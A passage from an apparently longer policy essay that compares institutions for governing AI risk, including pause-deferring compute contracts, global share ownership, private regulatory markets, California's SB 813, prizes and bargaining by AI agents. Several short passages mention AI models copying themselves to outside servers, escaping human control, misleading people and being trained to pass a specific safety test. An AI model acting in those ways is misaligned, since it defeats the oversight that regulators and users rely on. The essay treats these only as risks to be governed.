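Some of these aims conflict. If a developer doesn't have to pay its bills during a pause, it has less reason to avoid dangerous work in the first place. An agreement that includes China will take longer to negotiate than one between American companies. A small committee can react within days, but the public has little say in what it decides.

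### Contracts that allow for a pause

In a contingent contract, payments or duties change automatically when a defined event occurs. Many ordinary contracts contain a simple version, the force majeure clause, which excuses a party from its duties after a war, an earthquake or another event outside its control. Such clauses usually don't excuse payments, and a developer that chose to pause would probably not qualify anyway.

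A compute contract could include terms for pauses. Suppose a developer owes a cloud company $3 billion a month, $2 billion of it for training and research. An independent evaluator tests the developer's models. If a model copies itself to outside servers and keeps running there in more than a set share of trials, the developer must stop training more capable models. In return, it may defer up to six months of the $2 billion payments. If it defers all six and repays the $12 billion three years later with 6% annual interest, it pays about $14.3 billion. The clause is in effect a loan on terms agreed in advance, for a time when other lenders might refuse.

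The cloud company's income has now fallen from $3 billion to $1 billion a month. If each month it spends $400 million on electricity and staff and owes its bondholders $1.2 billion, it is $600 million short. Its bonds would therefore need a clause that postpones payments for the same six months.

Bondholders would want a higher return for taking this risk. Suppose the clause has a 10% chance of taking effect each year, a deferral makes default 5 percentage points more likely, and bondholders lose 60% of their money in a default. The expected loss is then 0.3% a year, or $240 million on $80 billion of bonds, which is less than 1% of what the developer pays for computing power. These probabilities are guesses, but a developer could afford the cost even if it were several times higher. The estimate fails if every developer pauses at once, because nobody would rent the idle chips and many bonds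 would stop paying in the same month.

Anthropic's option to pay Broadcom in notes already works a little like this, but a long pause could raise the interest rate just when the company needed relief.

The evaluator's test is the weakest part of this design. A developer short of cash might welcome a bad result, and one close to beating a rival might train its model to pass the exact test in the contract. A supplier that owned shares in the developer might prefer an evaluator who found no problems. Some of these problems can be avoided if a third party chooses and pays the evaluator, and if inspectors confirm that training has stopped before any payment is deferred.

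Governments have tried similar clauses in their own debt. In 2015 Grenada persuaded its bondholders to accept a clause that would let it postpone up to a year of payments if a severe hurricane struck. It used the clause after Hurricane Beryl in 2024, becoming the first country to do so with private bondholders. The clause depended on losses that a regional insurance body estimated from a model of the storm, so Grenada could not invoke it just by declaring a disaster.

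Argentina had more control over its trigger. It had issued securities that paid out when its economy grew fast enough, then changed how it calculated growth. On the new figures, growth in 2013 was just too low for a payment. Investors sued, and in 2023 a London court ordered Argentina to pay about €1.3 billion. Triggers that leave the decision to an official can also lead to lawsuits. In March 2023 the Swiss regulator wrote off about $17 billion of Credit Suisse bonds that were meant to absorb losses in a crisis, and in October 2025 a Swiss court ruled that the regulator had acted unlawfully.

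No AI developer is known to have a contract that defers payments for safety reasons. The closest theory, which is not specific to AI, comes from *The Quiet Hand of Regulation* (Andrei and Garlappi, 2025). It proposes payments between companies that depend on how much harm eventually occurs. Each company would pay or receive the difference between its own activity and the market average, multiplied by a price that depends on a public outcome.

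Suppose three AI developers use 30, 50 and 70 units of computing power for training. Developers above the average pay a price for each extra unit, and the money goes to those below it. The price is $50 million for each serious accident in the industry that year, so after four accidents it is $200 million a unit. The developer using 70 units is 20 above the average and pays $4 billion to the one using 30. After a year with no accidents, nobody pays. If a developer trains with one more unit, the average rises by a third of a unit, so the developer moves only two-thirds of a unit relative to the average. A developer that expects four accidents would therefore expect the extra unit to cost it about $133 million.

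Unlike an upfront fee, this method doesn't require a government to estimate the danger in advance, because each developer acts on what it privately knows. But a developer that sincerely expects no accidents won't slow down, and the price cannot account for a catastrophe that leaves nobody to pay. Developers would also have a reason to hide accidents, and the money would go to rivals instead of victims.

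### Letting the world buy in

Contracts can make a pause cheaper, but they leave the same people in control. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes spreading ownership instead. One or more companies would develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) under their government's rules, and people, pension funds and governments around the world could buy shares in them. In one version, the government and citizens of each foreign country could buy up to about 20% of the company, and shares with extra votes would go to citizens of countries that accepted a common framework for responsible AI.

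The host government would promise not to seize the company or impose punitive taxes on it. To make the promise believable, the company could put data centres in several countries. It could also give a group of governments digital keys, so that the data centres would stop if enough of them withheld their approval. Bostrom hopes that foreign leaders with money in the project would have less reason to sabotage or race against it.

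Bostrom argues that this would be fairer than an American government project, which would exclude 95.8% of the world's population. Even if every American had an equal stake in such a project, its Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality from 0 to 1, would be about 0.96, compared with roughly 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide. The comparison is reasonable for profits but weaker for control. Anthropic's listing let investors around the world buy its shares, but its seven founders kept a majority of the votes on general matters.

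A 20% stake might also be too small to stop a race. As with Google's stake in Anthropic, a country in the prisoner's dilemma would need to own more than half of its rival's shares before racing hurt it. Bostrom accepts that rivals would not currently abandon their own projects, and he expects shared ownership to reduce their urgency only somewhat.

The promise of no punitive taxes has a drawback too. If AI replaced most labour, governments might need to tax AI companies heavily to support everyone else, and foreign shareholders could then accuse them of breaking the promise. Ordinary taxes would still apply, but nobody knows in advance which taxes investors would consider punitive.

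Bostrom doesn't take a side on whether there should be one company or several. A single company with a large lead could stop to test its safeguards, whereas several companies would compete much as they do now. But the government would have to block or merge competing companies to leave only one, which would give enormous power to whoever controlled it.

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes another kind of shared ownership. Intelsat was an international organisation that owned a global network of communications satellites. Member countries invested in it, earned a return and voted roughly in proportion to their stakes. The paper argues that Intelsat is a better model than the Manhattan Project or the physics laboratory CERN, because the main uses of AGI will probably be commercial.

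Intelsat shows that countries can start such a venture quickly if they leave the hardest questions for later. Eleven countries signed an interim agreement in 1964, with the American member holding 61%, and the first satellite was in orbit the next year. The permanent agreement took effect only in 1973. The American share fell to about a quarter by the 1980s as other countries used the system more.

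Intelsat did not bind everyone, though. The Soviet Union set up a rival, Intersputnik. Members had promised that any separate systems they built would not do Intelsat serious economic harm, but in 1984 President Reagan declared that competing American satellites were in the national interest, and private companies entered the market. The competition was good for telephone customers, but a similar decision about AI could restart a race.

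Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, which includes a draft treaty, argues that most of the value of a joint project would come from having a monopoly on developing AGI and making it harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship. A real monopoly would meet more of the six requirements than any other arrangement considered here, since the members would be responsible for all of the risk and could stop without losing to a rival. But the United States and China have not accepted even a limit on training, so a treaty to merge their best laboratories is a long way off.

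### Private companies that regulate AI

A government that can't hire enough AI engineers could pay others to do the technical work. Hadfield and Clark (2023) propose in *Regulatory Markets* that governments set the result they want, license private regulators that can achieve it, and require AI companies to hire one. The regulators would compete on cost and convenience, and could write rules, inspect systems or collect fines. A regulator whose customers caused too much harm would lose its licence. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which would have to hire one of these regulators.

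In one example, the government wants to stop people from using AI to make biological weapons. It sets a date by which every frontier developer must hire a licensed company to try to break its models' safeguards. A panel of experts decides which companies are good enough, and raises the standard as methods improve. Such a company could also hold licences in several countries, so the United States and China could each set their own goals without first agreeing on technical rules.

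This would probably work best where harm is frequent and easy to count. For example, a government can compare how often self-driving cars crash under each regulator. For the worst risks, it would have to depend on the panel's judgment because it cannot wait to see which regulator allows a catastrophe, and the experts on the panel might be wrong or too close to the industry.

Another problem is how to pay the regulators. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models AI companies that see how thorough their regulator is before deciding how careful to be. Suppose good inspection tools cost a regulator $1 million per company, and the government pays it $2 million only for catching unsafe work. A regulator that buys the tools loses money, because companies see the tools and work safely, leaving it nothing to catch. The regulator therefore doesn't buy them, and companies cut corners.

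Now suppose the government always pays the $2 million unless it finds that the regulator missed something. A thorough regulator keeps $1 million in profit, and a careless one gets nothing once the government discovers its mistakes. In the model, this makes regulators invest and companies behave. It also slows companies down needlessly if the true risk is low, though less than direct government regulation does. The government still needs enough of its own experts to discover what the regulators missed.

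Hadfield and Clark cite two past failures as warnings. Credit rating agencies gave high marks to mortgage investments that collapsed in 2008. The agencies had no formal government oversight and were legally protected from the consequences of their errors. The American aviation authority relied on Boeing for much of its safety work and supervised it too little before two 737 MAX aircraft crashed. Competition between regulators could also fail because only a few companies train frontier models, and a regulator that lost one of them might lose a fifth of its income.

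Many of the best inspectors would come from AI companies and might still own shares in them. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests making these inspectors sell their shares, keeping people who recently worked in the industry off regulators' boards, and capping the proportion of such people on staff. These rules would reduce the conflict of interest, but a strict cap would also exclude some of the people who understand the newest models.

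California has taken a small step in this direction. Under SB 813, which Governor Newsom signed on September 9, 2026, a state agency will designate "independent verification organizations" to assess AI risks (signed text in GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). The agency has until January 2028 to decide who qualifies, so the first auditors may be more than a year away.

The law does not require any AI company to hire an auditor. A company may pay its own auditor, but the fee can't depend on the result. If the company is later sued, an audit under a recognised standard is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case. That gives companies some reason to be audited voluntarily, particularly where a court will ask whether they were careful enough. A company could still replace a strict auditor with a more lenient one the following year.

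The July version of the bill would have created a state commission to publish both minimum and advanced safety standards, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). Technology trade associations opposed the bill, and the final law has neither the commission nor the two sets of standards. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office calls the law a "voluntary flexible framework" in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

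Some developers now say they want more than this. The committee quotes a June 2026 essay in which Amodei called for mandatory outside testing of the largest models, with the power to block a release, like the power aviation regulators have over aircraft. Unlike SB 813, his proposal would bind every developer in the country above a certain size.

### Paying for safety work that rivals can copy

Regulators' tests can reveal a danger, but someone must also pay for the research that removes it. Governments and donors usually fund this research through grants, which pay for effort. Three other methods pay for results or add to what other people give.

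Prizes work best when the judges can recognise success. In the AI Cyber Challenge, which the American defence research agency DARPA finished in August 2025, teams built AI systems that find and repair flaws in software. In the final, the systems found 54 of the flaws the organisers had planted. They repaired 43 of those and also found 18 real flaws. The winning team received $4 million, and the competitors agreed to publish their systems for anyone to use.

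Prizes are harder to set for problems that nobody knows how to solve. In 2022 the Alignment Research Center, a safety research group, asked for ways to extract the information an AI system holds, even when its answers would otherwise mislead people. It received 197 proposals and paid $274,000, mostly for partial ideas. The contest brought new people to the problem but did not solve it.

An advance purchase commitment is a promise to buy a product if someone makes it. Donors promised $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcal disease, a major cause of pneumonia, to encourage companies to supply poor countries. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020) reported that the programme had helped vaccinate more than 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives. Companies had already developed suitable vaccines, so the programme is better evidence that such promises increase production than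 that they lead to new inventions.

Governments could use the same method for the devices inspectors would need to enforce a limit on AI training. For example, they could promise $1 billion for the first 100,000 chip monitors that survive six months of attacks by professional hackers. Companies would bear the cost of failed designs, and the public would pay only for one that worked. Such a contract would be much harder to write for "an AI system that shares human values", because there is no agreed test for that.

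Matching funds suit research whose results are hard to define. Karlan and List (2007) sent letters to about 50,000 past donors to an American charity and offered some of them a matching gift. The offer raised income per letter by 19%, but matching each dollar with three dollars worked no better than matching it with one. The quadratic formula that Trout would use for AI safety gives larger matches to projects with many supporters. On the cryptocurrency platform Gitcoin, which has used a similar formula, people created false accounts to collect more money. False accounts would be less of a problem if the contributors were a handful of known AI developers, though the developers could still agree to support one another's favourite projects.

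None of these methods limits how fast companies develop AI. In Gan's model, faster racing cancels part of the benefit, though the rest is still worth having.

### Could AI agents negotiate for everyone?

The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that people can settle many external harms themselves if rights are clear and bargaining costs little. Suppose a data centre's fans disturb 500 households, each willing to pay $40 a month for quiet, or $20,000 in total. Quieter fans would cost $12,000 a month, so a deal could benefit everyone, with a total gain of $8,000. But if negotiating takes $30 worth of each household's time a month, the total of $15,000 exceeds that gain, so they make no deal.

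AI agents could make that deal possible. If an agent could represent each household for $1 a month, negotiation would cost only $500. *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, a personal essay by Krier, a policy specialist at Google DeepMind, applies this idea to society as a whole. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues also expect agents to greatly reduce the cost of finding partners and making deals. Obadia (2026) sets out a British government research programme on agents that would negotiate for people and check that others kept their promises.

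This could be an improvement for noise, traffic or water use. AI catastrophes are different because easier negotiation does not remove the temptation to let others pay. The release described in the section on liability would earn its developer $20 billion and impose $100 billion of expected harm. Divided among 8 billion people, the harm is $12.50 each, and $2.50 each would be enough to pay the developer not to go ahead. But each person is almost as safe if they don't contribute. And if people did pay, other developers could threaten to build something dangerous to collect money too.

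A legislature could avoid the threats by giving the public a right to be free of the risk, so that developers had to pay. It would then have to decide whether any one person could block a release by refusing permission. Either way, assigning the rights is a political decision that somebody must make before the agents can start.

Firms face the same temptation when they bargain with one another. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models firms that replace workers with AI. Each firm saves on wages, but its former workers spend less at every firm, so the firms together automate more than is good for them. A deal between one firm and its own workers can't fix this, because most of the lost sales fall on other firms. A deal among all the firms would also fail, even if negotiation cost nothing, because each firm would still gain by automating while the others held back.

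Agents could help enforce a firm's promises if they could quickly detect when it broke one. Repeated bargaining might then succeed where a single deal fails, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. This benefit depends more on what the agents are allowed to inspect than on how well they negotiate.

The agents would also have to be reliable and roughly equal in ability. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) tested agents that bought and sold consumer goods, and found that some did better than others and that buyers' agents sometimes spent more than their users could afford. Newer agents may make fewer such mistakes. But if rich people and companies can buy better agents, cheaper bargaining could make them richer at other people's expense. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) introduces a test of whether self-interested agents can write contracts that leave both sides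 better off, with terms ranging from formal language to ordinary English.

### The case for the institutions we have

All of these designs have had much less testing than ordinary companies, courts and markets, which is Bostrom's main reason for building on corporate ownership. Investors, judges and officials already understand property rights, and many powerful people would lose money if a government ignored them. A new institution for AGI would have no such history, and in its first years it might have to withstand the greatest struggle for power in the world.

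A treaty organisation could take a decade to create, but some AI companies expect extremely capable systems within a few years. Companies that can raise money and hire engineers already exist. In a preamble to a later version of the paper, Bostrom describes the proposal as "basically the status quo", though he does not hold it with great conviction. On this view, the best policy may be to improve present arrangements gradually and avoid drastic changes such as nationalisation.

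Old institutions can also act quickly in an emergency. In March 2020, as markets fell during the pandemic, the Federal Reserve announced several new lending programmes in less than two weeks, using emergency powers that date from the 1930s. That July, the American government agreed to pay Pfizer and its partner BioNTech $1.95 billion for 100 million doses of a vaccine that regulators did not authorise until December. Both responses relied on existing law and ordinary contracts.

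People can also do plenty about AI under existing law. Cibralic and colleagues suggest that frontier developers and cloud companies keep separate teams for AI risk and give staff a formal way to take warnings to senior managers. A small business could start by naming an executive responsible for AI and listing where it uses it. The White House Accord, the first insurance policies for AI and the conditions the attorneys general placed on OpenAI are further signs that institutions are adjusting.

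New arrangements have also failed. OpenAI capped investors' profits in 2019, an original attempt to share the wealth from AI, but dropped the cap in 2025. A new regulator can fall under the influence of the companies it supervises, which know far more about AI than anyone else. A badly designed institution with a legal monopoly could be harder to correct than a badly run company.

This case is strongest if AI causes many small accidents before a large one. Courts, insurers and regulators mostly learn from accidents, and the pauses in summer 2026 suggest that AI companies do too. The case is much weaker if the first serious failure could be permanent. Unlike a Federal Reserve lending mistake, the release of an AI system that had escaped human control could not be reversed. Bostrom accepts that AGI may be unusual in this way, which is why he does not rule out stronger government supervision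 or a single company.

### Can a flexible rule resist pressure?

If a rule can be revised as AI changes, powerful people who dislike it may also be able to get it revised. Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026 and removed the promise to pause. Governments have also loosened their own rules. Euro members had agreed to keep their budget deficits below 3% of output, but when France and Germany broke the limit, finance ministers suspended the penalty procedure in November 2003 and loosened the rules in 2005. The pressure to loosen a rule is usually greatest once following it starts to require sacrifices.

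A fixed rule is not necessarily safer, because changing circumstances can make it useless. For example, improved training methods would do this to a limit on computing power.

One answer is to make rules easier to tighten than to loosen. An evaluator's warning could immediately reduce the permitted amount of training, while raising it again would require a second evaluator, published reasons and a 90-day wait. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-damaging chemicals has a similar way to tighten its rules. Its members can speed up cuts to chemicals it already covers by a two-thirds vote, which binds every member without a new treaty. They have done so several times since 1990.

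Under the compute contract above, a false alarm that triggered a 90-day wait would lead the developer to defer about $6 billion, and a rival outside the agreement would gain three months. After a few false alarms, companies and voters might demand a weaker rule or none at all. The evaluator therefore has to be accurate as well as independent, and the rule should specify in advance what evidence would end a pause.

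The designs would work better in combination. For example, a government could require every large developer to hire a licensed regulator, and the regulator's warning could trigger the deferral clauses in compute contracts. The table judges each one separately:

| Design | Charges for shared risk? | Keeps stopping affordable? | Binds all serious competitors? | Reacts quickly? | Funds shared safety work? | Preserves public influence? |
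|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts that defer payments | No, it mainly moves costs in time | Yes, for a limited pause | Only those who sign | Yes, if the test stays up to date | No | Little, since the contracts are private |
| Payments tied to later harm | Yes, if people survive to collect | Partly, since slower developers receive money | Only if a law requires it | Yes, the price follows accidents | No | Little |
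| Open Global Investment | No, it leaves this to governments | Only if one company has a long lead | Only with a single company and no foreign rival | Yes, but executives decide | No | Some, mostly for people with money |
| Intelsat-style venture | Largely, because members own the whole project | Yes, if it has a monopoly | Yes, if every major power joins | Slow to create | Yes, members share the cost | Some, through governments |
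| Regulatory markets | Partly, through fines and fees | No | Yes, within countries that require them | Fairly, if regulators keep investing | Partly, they pay for better tests | Yes, governments set the goals |
| SB 813 as signed | No | No | No, it is voluntary | Slowly, with criteria due by 2028 | Very little | Some, the state chooses who qualifies |
| Prizes, purchase promises and matching | No | No | No, they set no limits | Yes, for well-defined problems | Yes | Some, if public bodies choose the goals |
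| Bargaining by AI agents | Only for harms with clear rights | No | No, each party can still defect | Yes | No | Depends on who has the best agents |
| Existing institutions | Partly, for harms that courts can handle | Partly, if suppliers agree to wait | Not yet | Sometimes, usually after an accident | Partly, through grants and donations | Yes, while governments still need people |
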